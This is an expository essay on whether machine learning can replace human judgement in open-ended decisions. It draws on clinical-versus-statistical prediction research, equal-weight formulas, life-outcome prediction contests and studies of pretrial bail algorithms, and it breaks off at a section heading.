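# Can machine learning replace human judgement in open-ended decisions?

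## What a decision contains, and what makes it open-ended

Machine learning is a way of building computer systems by fitting them to data instead of writing their rules by hand. In the 1960s and 1970s, artificial intelligence programs followed rules written by experts. This worked for chess and for robots in tightly controlled factories but failed in messier settings. For example, people can recognise a friend's face at a glance but cannot say how they do it, so nobody can write the rules for a program to follow. With machine learning, engineers instead collect photographs labelled with names, and an algorithm adjusts the system until it can correctly name the person in a new photograph.

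*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) describes the output of machine learning systems as prediction, meaning the use of known information to generate new information. The new information can be about the future, such as whether a borrower will repay, or the present, such as whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour. Machine learning systems now match or beat people at many of these tasks. But many decisions people make have no recorded right answer, no agreed goal or no fixed list of options. Whether a machine can take over such decisions depends on what they contain besides a prediction.

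### The parts of a decision

A decision has four parts: the options, the probability of each outcome under each option, the value of each outcome, and the choice that follows. *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2016) divides a visit to the doctor along similar lines. The data are X-rays and blood tests, and the prediction is how the patient would fare under treatment A or treatment B. The judgement is the weighing of those predictions against the patient's age, family and feelings about side effects. The action and its outcome follow.

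Numbers make the division clearer. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection and can either start a course of drugs today or wait a week. A model fitted to the records of earlier patients puts the chance of infection at 20 per cent, and the figure is sound. The drug makes the hands shake for some weeks. The doctor has two such patients, a concert pianist and a retired man who would hardly mind the shaking, and on a scale from 0 to 100 they value the possible outcomes like this:

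| Outcome | Pianist | Retired man |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, infected | 70 | 82 |
| Treated, not infected | 80 | 92 |
| Waited, infected | 30 | 30 |
| Waited, not infected | 100 | 100 |

For the pianist, the expected value of treatment is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 80 = 78 and the expected value of waiting is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 100 = 86, so she should wait. For the retired man, who faces the same probability, waiting is also worth 86, but treatment is worth 0.2 × 82 + 0.8 × 92 = 90, so he should start the drugs.

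The general rule is to treat when the probability of infection exceeds C / (B + C), where C is what a healthy patient loses by taking the drug and B is what an infected patient gains. The pianist's threshold is 20/60, or 33 per cent, and the retired man's is 8/60, or 13 per cent. A better test might settle both cases by moving the probability down to 5 per cent or up to 60, where the two patients agree, but it cannot measure B or C, which set the thresholds.

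Credit-card fraud has the same structure, and Agrawal and colleagues use it as an example. A bank that knows whether a payment is fraudulent knows whether to refuse it. The bank has to work out how much it would lose by refusing an honest payment, and how much by approving a fraudulent one, only if it is unsure.

People usually call whatever the doctor or the bank adds to the probability "judgement", but they use the word for three different activities. The first is estimating by eye, as when a nurse glances at a patient and thinks he is getting worse. This is prediction without a formula, and a learned system competes with it directly. The second, which Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb mean by the word, is deciding how good or bad outcomes are, such as how bad a tremor is for a pianist. The third, which lawyers and philosophers often mean, is applying a general concept to a particular case, such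 as deciding whether three days was "reasonable notice".

An example close to this last use of the word "judgement" comes from MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Machines Can't Do (Yet) in Real Work Settings*, which draws on thirty case studies of people working with AI. A system for assessing life-insurance applicants found in some medical records a drug that doctors prescribe against nausea both during chemotherapy and in pregnancy, but it could not tell which was the reason. Legal disputes test more directly whether a machine can also take over the application of rules. A model that estimates better than an experienced person has outdone human judgement only in the sense of estimation. Somebody still has to frame the question, weigh the outcomes and work out how a general rule applies to the case at hand.

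### What cheap prediction does to judgement

The economists' model begins with a textbook choice between a safe action, whose payoff is S in every state of the world, and a risky one, whose payoff is either high (R) or low (r) depending on the state. In the textbook version, the decision-maker already knows the risky action's payoff in each state. Agrawal and colleagues instead assume that the decision-maker has to work out these payoffs by thinking, which takes time, and they call this thinking judgement.

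Suppose the safe action pays S = 60, and the risky action pays R = 100 if it is right and r = 0 if it is wrong. There are two equally likely states, and in each the risky action has an even chance of being right. Someone with neither a forecast nor judgement takes the safe 60, since the risky action is worth only 50 on average. A perfect forecast alone leaves the payoff at 60, because a person who knows which state is coming, but not what to do in it, still takes the safe action. Judgement alone, if it takes no effort, raises the expected payoff to 70, because one time in four the risky action is right in both states, and the person can take it without knowing which state will occur. With both, the expected payoff is 80. A forecast also saves effort, since nobody needs to think through a state that will not occur.

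So prediction and judgement are mostly complements in this model, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. One exception is when thinking is too slow to be worth the delay, so nobody does it and the forecast adds nothing. The other is when thinking is already quick. Speeding it up then helps a person without a forecast more than a person with one, because the person without one has two states to think through, and prediction and judgement become substitutes at the margin. The model can't establish whether machines could do the judging, because it assumes that only humans can.

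The 2016 article concluded that human judgement will become more valuable as machines lower the cost of prediction. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) narrowed this claim in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. Better prediction raises the value of judgement about hidden drawbacks, including exceptions that no formula covers, and lowers the value of judgement about hidden opportunities. Suppose the doctor waits by default when she has no good test. Noticing another drawback of the drug changes nothing, and only an unexpected reason to treat could change her decision. If she then gets an accurate test and it comes back positive, she treats by default. Another reason to treat is now redundant, but it is valuable to notice that the patient already takes something that reacts badly with the drug.

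A reader who commented on Agrawal and Goldfarb's article asked why a program that can predict the human consensus on an ethical question could not simply adopt that consensus. The article had described how engineers made city driving tractable by having a machine predict what a human driver would do. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, mention an older case. In 1987 the economist John Rust built a statistical model of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Rust used the record of when Zurcher replaced engines to infer how he traded the cost of a new engine against the cost of running an old one, without having to ask him how costly he considered a breakdown.

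*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* accepts that prediction can replace judgement. Each time a person overrules a machine because of a hidden cost, the intervention becomes data, and with enough interventions the machine can learn to predict when such costs arise. The paper gives three obstacles: rare events never yield enough examples, privacy keeps some of the relevant facts out of the data, and workers who expect the machine to take their jobs have a reason to train it badly. One could add that a machine trained on people's choices learns their mistakes along with their values. Using Zurcher's record to learn what he should have done, for example, assumes that he chose well.

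### Four things an open-ended decision can lack

Learning from past choices works when such choices exist and resemble the next one. Many decisions do not meet this condition or a related one. A decision is open-ended when it lacks at least one of four things.

A decision may be open-ended because it has no fixed list of options. A bank can approve or refuse a payment, but a town whose largest factory has closed has no set list of uses for the site, and most of the work is finding a good idea. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) calls the ability to see something worth doing "opportunity judgement". Suppose a worker has probability γ of spotting a further improvement each time round, and stops when they fail to spot one. If each improvement is worth M, the expected total is γM / (1 − γ), which is M at γ = 0.5 and 4M at γ = 0.8. A tool that doubles M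 therefore adds four times as much value for a worker with γ = 0.8 as for one with γ = 0.5. Opportunity judgement is a different skill from noticing a hidden opportunity in an existing option. This is why the 2025 paper can find that opportunity judgement always complements the tool, although the 2018 paper found that noticing hidden opportunities is a substitute for prediction.

An open-ended decision may lack an agreed goal. When a family considers whether an elderly mother should go on living alone, one daughter may care most about preventing falls, while the mother cares most about staying in her own home. The family cannot work out whose concern should come first from an estimate of the risk of a fall, even an accurate one.

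A decision may lack an outcome label, the recorded result that engineers use to train a model and score its predictions. An employer learns how the people it hired turned out, but not how the rejected applicants would have done. For some decisions, no later event could serve as the label. For example, nothing that happens after a city unveils a war memorial proves that the jury picked the right design.

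A decision may also have few similar past cases. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of American presidential elections, which happen only once every four years. A government facing a new disease has even fewer cases to draw on.

This list draws on two older distinctions. *The new science of management decision* (Simon, 1960) distinguishes programmed from non-programmed decisions. A programmed decision, such as reordering office supplies, recurs so often that an organisation has worked out a procedure for it. A non-programmed decision is new, badly structured, or important enough to need its own treatment; Simon's example was Eisenhower's decision to launch the Normandy landings. Simon regarded the two types as ends of a continuum. He also counted the search for possible courses of action as part of deciding, before the choice between them.

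The statistician Leonard Savage had made a related distinction in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Calculating expected value, as in the doctor's example, requires listing every act, state of the world and consequence in advance. Savage thought this reasonable only inside what he called a small world, a simplified version of part of the larger one. Nobody can plan even a picnic by listing every possibility. His theory describes how to choose within a small world but gives little guidance on what that world should include.

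People often reduce an open-ended decision to a prediction without saying so. Recruitment looks open-ended, for example, but Agrawal and colleagues describe it as predicting which applicants will perform best in the job. A machine can learn to make that prediction, provided somebody has decided what performing best means and which record to measure it by.

Even the most open-ended decisions do not necessarily have to stay with people. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* speculates that machines may handle common situations, because experience has shown what to do in them, and also the rarest and murkiest ones, because nobody knows anything better than a default, which is easy to program. People would keep the situations in between, where a forecast is available and thinking about it is worthwhile. This is loose as a forecast about jobs, but it distinguishes decisions that are hard for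 a machine from decisions that a person would make better.

### What it would mean to replace a person

"Can the machine replace the person?" can mean at least three things: whether the machine can produce results as good as the person's, whether it can decide for the same reasons, and whether it can have the same authority to decide. Rust's model could forecast when Zurcher would pull a bus out of service. Perfect forecasts would have matched his results, but the model still would not have taken account of the odd noise that worried him, and it had no power to send a bus to the garage.

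Equal results are the easiest of the three to test when there is an outcome label, but they are much harder to establish without one. Shared reasons matter little in bus maintenance, but they matter a good deal to someone who has lost a claim and wants to know why. Authority depends more on law and organisation than on accuracy. For example, Kira Systems sells software that scans contracts and predicts which clauses matter, far faster than a lawyer could. Agrawal and colleagues note that lawyers still make the decisions because regulation requires it.

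A person can also keep the right to make a decision while a machine in effect makes it. Agrawal and colleagues borrow a distinction from organisational economics between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever in effect decides. They model a person with formal authority over many decisions and limited attention. That person does best by attending to the cases where judgement matters most and letting the machine's prediction settle the rest, including some that the person would have decided better. The machine then has real authority over those decisions, even though nobody has formally handed them over.

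### Why language models changed the question

Until a few years ago, whether a request was standard or unusual seemed a useful test of whether a machine could handle it. Stitch Fix, an online clothing retailer, used a machine-learning system to recommend clothes and let customers add a note for their stylist. A customer might write that her husband was coming home from a posting overseas. The system couldn't use such notes, and MIT Sloan Management Review gave them as one reason the company employed thousands of human stylists.

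Language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in reply, have removed that boundary. They accept the note as the customer wrote it and answer with suggestions. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) describes the same shift in company strategy. Algorithms overtook human traders early because trading relies on numerical data. Strategists work from news, customers' stories and market reports, and they write plans, memos and speeches, all of which computers had struggled with.

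Language models can now contribute to the parts of a decision that older economics reserved for people. A model can propose a dozen uses for the factory site, so a decision no longer has to come with a list of options before a machine can help. It can also give a plausible answer about what the pianist would probably mind most. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* treats generative AI as supplying some of both kinds of judgement: finding opportunities and matching actions to circumstances. But a proposal about what the family should care about does not bring the daughter and the mother to agree, and fluent wording does not give a plan for a new disease any more past cases to support it.

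The quality of the proposals is difficult to measure because open-ended decisions have no answer key. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI systems have overtaken experts fastest on tasks that are bounded, well specified and open to evaluation. For work without an answer key, testers instead ask people which result they prefer. OpenAI did this with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, then graded the results without knowing whether a person or a machine had produced them. They rated the best 2025 model's output as good as or better than the human expert's in just under half the tasks. The graders agreed with one another only to a limited extent, so that figure depends partly on who was grading.

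## Clinicians against simple formulas

When records show who was right, researchers can give a person and a formula the same cases and count the errors each makes. Psychologists were doing this by the 1940s, with formulas simple enough to work out by hand. The formulas multiply each fact about a case by a weight and add up the results. Statisticians fit the weights to past cases, which makes the formulas a simple form of machine learning.

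### Meehl's comparison

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas. The clinicians, most of them psychologists, had predicted outcomes such as academic success, relapse and violence. They combined the facts about each person in their heads, while the formulas used arithmetic. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had (Kahneman and Klein, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, 2009).

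Kahneman describes a typical study in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Fourteen counsellors predicted the first-year grades of university students. They interviewed each student for 45 minutes and also had school grades, several aptitude tests and a four-page personal statement. A formula that used only school grades and one of the tests was more accurate than eleven of the fourteen counsellors.

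Later studies mostly had similar results. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that the formulas were on average about 10 per cent more accurate than the clinicians. The formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and the clinicians did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. The rest were close to ties. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), Grove and Meehl had counted 64 studies in which the formulas did better, 8 in which the clinicians did better, and 64 near-ties.

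Simple formulas usually match clinicians or modestly outperform them. Even a tie favours the formula, because it takes almost no time to apply to each new patient.

### Why formulas win

People are better at noticing relevant information than at combining it. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) cites a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Expert doctors scored each patient's biopsy on several features and then rated the overall severity. A formula that combined the feature scores predicted how long the patients lived, but the doctors' overall ratings did not.

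People are also inconsistent. A clinician who sees the same file twice may reach different conclusions because he is tired or has just seen a much worse case. To measure how much this reduces accuracy, Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, built a model of each clinician's judgments and compared its accuracy with the clinician's.

Goldberg used data from 29 clinical psychologists, each of whom had rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on eleven scores from a personality test. For each psychologist, he fitted a formula that predicted that psychologist's ratings from the same scores. He did not use the patients' actual diagnoses in this step, so the formula contained no knowledge of psychosis beyond the psychologist's own. Even so, 25 of the 29 formulas matched the diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated. When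 Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

The gain was small, however. Goldberg measured accuracy by correlation, where 0 means that the ratings are no guide to the diagnoses and 1 means that the two line up perfectly. The average psychologist scored 0.28 and the average model 0.31. An equation that Goldberg took from earlier research on judgement shows where the difference comes from:

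judge's correlation = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Here Rₑ is how well the best additive formula predicts the diagnoses (0.46), and G is how closely the psychologist's weighting agrees with that formula (0.68). Rₛ is how closely the psychologist's ratings follow his or her own weights (0.77), and C is valid insight that no additive formula captures (0.08). The model applies the psychologist's weights perfectly, so it scores G × Rₑ = 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. The psychologist gets only 0.31 × 0.77 = 0.24 from the same weights, and insight adds a little over 0.04. The psychologists saw something in the test results that their models missed, but they lost more by not following their own weights consistently.

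Dawes knew of one published exception. In 1976 Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to pick the 30 of 60 firms that would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74 per cent of the firms correctly, and the models of the officers classified 72 per cent correctly. Goldberg then reanalysed the data after rescaling some financial ratios with very skewed distributions, and most of the models beat the officers they were based on. Ranking the firms by their ratio of assets to liabilities, without modelling any officer, was right 80 per cent of the time.

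The damage from inconsistency is easier to see in errors than in correlations. For any set of estimates, the mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. Bias is the average error, and noise is the spread of the errors around that average, measured as a standard deviation. In a hypothetical example, two doctors each estimate twice, from the same file, how many days a patient will spend in hospital, and neither recognises the file the second time. The patient stays ten days.

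| | First estimate | Second estimate | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 8 | 16 | 2 | 4 | 4 + 16 = 20 |
| Doctor B | 13 | 15 | 4 | 1 | 16 + 1 = 17 |

Doctor A is less biased than Doctor B, but her estimates vary so much that she does worse overall. A formula that always gave her average estimate, 12 days, would cut her mean squared error from 20 to 4. Always giving Doctor B's average estimate would cut his error only from 17 to 16, because nearly all of it is bias, which a model of him would reproduce. Correcting that bias requires comparing his estimates with when patients actually go home.

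Averaging the judgements of several people also reduces noise. The mean rating of Goldberg's 29 psychologists had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, higher than the average model's, but few clinics could afford to have 29 psychologists read every file. Fitting a model to the mean rating brought no further gain, presumably because averaging had already cancelled out most of the noise.

### Equal weights

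One possible explanation of Goldberg's result is that a model captures a clinician's wisdom without the carelessness in how they apply it. Dawes and his colleague Corrigan tested this by replacing the clinicians' weights with random ones. They kept only the direction of each variable, so that better grades, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. They also tried giving every variable the same weight. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the true answers in five studies.

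| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
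| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights did better than either. The models had therefore preserved mostly the direction of each variable's effect, which a beginner might also know. The Oregon ratings are the weakest evidence here, since the figure for the judges is based on only 23 students. The ellipse results count against the common objection that real patterns are too intricate for addition, because the experimenters had calculated each value by multiplying the ellipse's features in pairs, and simple addition still came very close.

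An equal-weights formula puts the variables on a common scale and adds them. Dawes mentions two applicants to graduate school, one with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. Suppose applicants average 650 and 3.5, with standard deviations of 100 and 0.2. The applicant with the higher test score is one standard deviation above average on the test and one below on grades, for a total of 0. The other gets 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 and ranks higher.

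The exact weights matter little because different weightings of the same variables tend to rank people alike. Even when two variables X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. Dawes estimated that weights fitted to past cases beat equal weights on new cases only when there are 15 or 20 past cases for each variable.

Equal weights need no past outcomes, so they can also be used for decisions that have no outcome label. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one that would stop an armed person more reliably, and the American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that it would cause worse injuries. While the two sides argued over particular bullets, the researchers Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on stopping power, serious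 injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on how much each aim should count, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the three aims equally. The bullet with the highest score stopped people more effectively than the one in use and was less likely to injure them, and the city council accepted it.

The arithmetic helped because one bullet was better than the old one in every respect, which people had missed while arguing over particular bullets. It did not settle whose priorities were right, and people still had to supply the aims and the ratings. Dawes thinks people's expertise lies in knowing what to look for, and that a formula is better at adding it up.

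### The broken leg

Meehl himself described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no weight for broken legs, because they are too rare among past cases for anyone to estimate one. A person can predict without such statistics that the professor will stay at home.

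It is hard to tell which facts justify overriding a formula, as the professor's broken leg does. His injury is easy to verify and leaves little doubt about the outcome. But a clinician may override a formula because a patient seemed sincere or the case felt unusual. If a formula makes yes-or-no predictions and is right 83 times in 100, a clinician who reverses predictions at random will undo about five correct ones for each error corrected. Reversing predictions improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the clinician chooses.

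*Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) describes a study by Leli and Filskov of a formula that identified progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence test results. The formula was right in 83 per cent of cases. Working from the same results without it, experienced clinicians were right in 58 per cent of cases and inexperienced ones in 63 per cent. When the clinicians were given the formula's answer but could override it, the experienced group rose to 75 per cent and the inexperienced group to 68 per cent. Both groups would have done better by always following the formula. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians make too many exceptions when they are free to override a formula.

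This does not fully test Meehl's case, because the clinicians had only the test results and could not have learned of a broken leg. Clinicians who meet their patients might hear of one, but Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the data included interviews, so the extra information seems to have misled them more often than it helped. Whether extra information helps is also a question when judges overrule risk scores for defendants.

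People can also go wrong by discarding a formula after seeing it fail. Goldberg devised a rule for diagnosing psychosis that added three of the personality test's scores and subtracted two others. Its results had a correlation of 0.44 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.39 for the best of the 29 psychologists. According to Dawes, a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using the rule because it made obvious errors. Staff could have corrected those errors and kept using the rule for the other patients.

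### When intuition deserves trust

Some experts seem to have the kind of insight that Goldberg's psychologists mostly lacked. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that professional intuition goes wrong, while Klein studied experts whose intuition works. They expected to disagree in their joint paper, but they settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular, with stable links between the signs an expert can observe and what happens next. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those links through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A regular environment can still be uncertain. In poker, for example, a good player loses many hands, but the best play reliably improves the odds.

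Firefighting commanders meet both conditions, because fire behaves in regular ways and a commander soon sees whether a plan is working. Klein and his colleagues found that commanders usually thought of only one plan, rather than choosing between two as the researchers had expected. The commanders imagined carrying it out, adjusted it if they foresaw a problem, and turned to another plan only if they could not fix the first. They could work this way because they had spent more than a decade learning how fire spreads through a building and what a house looks like before it collapses.

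The evidence for this skill is weaker than Goldberg's evidence against his psychologists. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues and their record of successes, without comparing their judgements with a formula's. Firmer evidence comes from a study of nurses in neonatal intensive care, who could spot babies with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Interviewers drew out the signs the nurses relied on, including some missing from the medical literature and a few opposite to those in adults. Other nurses could then learn these signs from a training programme.

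Stock picking does not meet the condition of regularity. If public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, investors would already have bought it and pushed the price up. Kahneman and Klein therefore treat the future price of an individual share as close to unpredictable. A fund manager gets feedback every day, but most of it reflects luck, so years of experience can increase confidence without improving skill.

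Feedback can mislead even where the environment is regular. Dawes describes a waiter who decides that certain customers will tip badly, serves them less attentively and gets a small tip. The waiter's experience confirms the prediction whether or not it was right to begin with. Experts also can't rely on how sure they feel. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt that he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as certain about the next candidate.

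An expert's intuition is better than a guess when the environment is regular and feedback is clear, but it may still be less accurate than a formula, because those conditions also provide good data for fitting one. Kahneman and Klein think formulas have a particular advantage where the signs are weak but real, because people tend to miss faint regularities or use them inconsistently.

### Outcomes that no method predicts well

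A formula can predict better than a clinician and still be inaccurate. In one case, a formula's predictions had a correlation of about 0.4 with later ratings of graduate students, compared with about 0.2 for the admissions committee's. On hearing this, one dean wrote that "twice nothing is nothing". Squaring the correlations shows that the formula accounts for 16 per cent of the variation in the ratings and the committee for 4 per cent. Dawes replied that the dean was assuming somebody could predict the other 84 per cent.

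The Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020), tested how much of that remainder modern methods could recover. It used data from a study that had followed more than 4,000 children born in large American cities around 2000. Competing teams received nearly 13,000 variables about the families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family had suffered material hardship or eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. The organisers gave the teams these outcomes for half of the families and scored the final predictions on families whose outcomes they had withheld.

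160 teams submitted predictions, many of them using machine learning. The organisers scored each set by R², which is 0 for predictions no better than predicting the average for every family and 1 for perfect ones. The best scores were about 0.2 for material hardship and school grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, roughly what Goldberg's rule achieved with five test scores. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than the organisers' baseline, which used just four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and the outcome itself or a similar measure at age nine.

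The teams used very different techniques but tended to make errors on the same families, which suggests that the data or the outcomes limited accuracy, rather than the choice of model. Dawes recommended 15 or 20 cases per variable, but the data had several times as many variables as families to learn from. The contest compared models only with one another, so it does not show whether a teacher or social worker who knew the families would have done better.

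Newer models have done well with much larger sets of records. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens and colleagues (2024) applied the type of neural network behind language models to Danish registers of health, work and income, which cover about six million people. Their model predicted who would die within four years more accurately than the other methods they tried. But death is a different outcome from school grades or eviction, and the Danish registers record events day by day, so the result does not show that a newer model would have won the Fragile Families Challenge by a wide margin.

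Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions were poor. Their paper, *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks*, attributes part of the error to circumstances that the surveys had missed or measured badly, and part to events after the last data were collected. Better surveys and more families might reduce the errors from missing information, but no model could have detected an accident at age twelve from records that ended at age nine.

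## Releasing or detaining defendants before trial

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends on a prediction of how the defendant will behave over the next few months. Courts handle millions of such cases a year and record what happens to the people they release, so bail has become the main test of whether a formula can do better than a judge.

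### What judges have to predict

The law specifies which risk judges should consider. In New York City, they should consider the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*). Other places add the risk that the defendant will commit a new crime. Judges are not supposed to assess guilt or punish anyone at this stage, so bail is a narrower decision than sentencing, where they also have to balance retribution and mercy.

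A judge can release a defendant on a promise to return, attach conditions such as drug treatment, demand money bail or order detention. Defendants who cannot pay bail stay in jail, so researchers usually reduce these options to release and detention.

Judges decide quickly and with little information. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where hearings generally lasted less than five minutes. The defendant appeared by video from the jail, and the prosecutor almost never attended. Judges usually decided before the hearing, based on a report that listed the charges, the criminal record, the address and a risk score.

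Judges also get poor feedback. They may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but they never find out whether someone they jailed would have come back to court. Their work therefore at best partly meets Kahneman and Klein's second condition for trusting intuition, which is practice with clear feedback.

### The New York simulation

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) describes a model fitted to New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, using only information that judges had at the hearing. The model consists of many decision trees. Each tree sorts defendants into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they are under 25 and then whether they have missed court before, and gives each group an estimated risk. The program builds the trees one after another, and each corrects some of the earlier trees' errors.

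The researchers then simulated a court that ranks defendants by predicted risk and releases the safest first. If that court jailed as many people as the judges had, failures to appear in court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider, would fall by up to 24.7 per cent. If it instead allowed as many failures to appear as the judges had, it could jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people. Every category of crime, including violent crime, also fell in the simulation.

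The judges erred most visibly with the riskiest defendants. They released nearly half of the 1 per cent whom the model ranked as riskiest, and 56 per cent of those released failed to appear in court. Leniency alone cannot explain this, because the same judges jailed people with much lower predicted risks.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

No judge used the model, so its reported success depends on how well the researchers estimated what would have happened if judges had. Because a jailed defendant cannot miss a court date, the records contain outcomes only for the people whom judges released, a limitation known as the selective labels problem.

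Suppose that 100 defendants have identical records. Forty have a relative in court who promises to bring them back, and 10 per cent of them would miss their court date if released. The other sixty have no such relative, and half of them would miss it. The judge notices the relatives, releases the forty and jails the sixty, and four of those released fail to appear.

A model fitted to these records has no information about relatives, so it puts the risk at 10 per cent for all 100 defendants, and the judge appears to have jailed 60 people for no reason. But if the court released everyone, 34 would fail to appear: four of the 40 the judge released and 30 of the 60 the judge jailed.

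Kleinberg and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Cases in New York are assigned to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 people. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to appear, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 fail to appear. The researchers know what happened to all 90 people the lenient judge released, so they can have the model pick ten of them to jail without having to guess any outcomes. If seven of those ten had failed to appear, the remaining 80 include only 11 failures, three fewer than the strict judge had at the same release rate.

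This method can test what happens when a court jails more people than the lenient judge did, but not what happens when it releases someone she jailed. The model also benefits from her decisions, because she had already jailed ten defendants using whatever she noticed in court. The method therefore compares a strict judge with a lenient judge assisted by a model. For the city-wide figures, the researchers had to estimate the missing outcomes from those of released defendants with similar records, a step that goes wrong in the example of the relatives.

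### Harms that the model leaves out

Even complete data on outcomes would not show that a judge who departs from the model has made a mistake. Suppose two defendants each have a 20 per cent chance of missing court. One is accused of shoplifting and looks after two small children alone, and the other is accused of threatening a former partner. A judge might release the first and jail the second. Their cases are equal under a model that predicts only failure to appear, but the judge may have weighed harms that the model does not predict. Economists call these omitted payoffs.

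Kleinberg and colleagues checked two of the most likely explanations for the judges' choices, that judges care most about violent crime or that they care most about racial inequality in who goes to jail. In the simulations, the model could reduce violent crime and racial disparities while also reducing missed court dates, so neither concern explains the choices well. Researchers can run such checks only for harms that appear in the data, and court records rarely include what happens to a defendant's children.

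A later paper by Rambachan on New York City gives a more cautious estimate. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, he found that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. Some of the other judges may also be making mistakes that look the same in the data as different priorities.

### Scores and recommendations in Kentucky

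A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a defendant's risk score when setting bail. Megan Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that judges changed how they set bail but released only slightly more people, and drifted back to their old habits over time. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose. These results fell far short of the gains that Kleinberg and colleagues had simulated for New York.

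The law also let researchers separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a score. Before June 2011, Kentucky judges could see risk scores but received no advice on how to use them, according to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023), a newsletter summary of the research. From that month they also received recommendations, but only for defendants who scored below a cut-off. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared decisions with and without this advice. In marginal cases, recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent.

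Albright suggests that judges responded to the recommendation because it reduced the blame they would face for a mistake. It did not give them better information about risk, since the prediction was the same with or without it. If a defendant commits a crime after release, the judge takes the blame unless she can point to an official recommendation that she followed. Albright's large effect is compatible with Stevenson's small one, because Albright measured bail decisions in marginal cases and Stevenson measured how many defendants got out of jail overall.

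Elections seem to influence judges in a similar way. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. Judges can therefore agree with an algorithm more often without making better decisions.

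### Which overrides beat the algorithm

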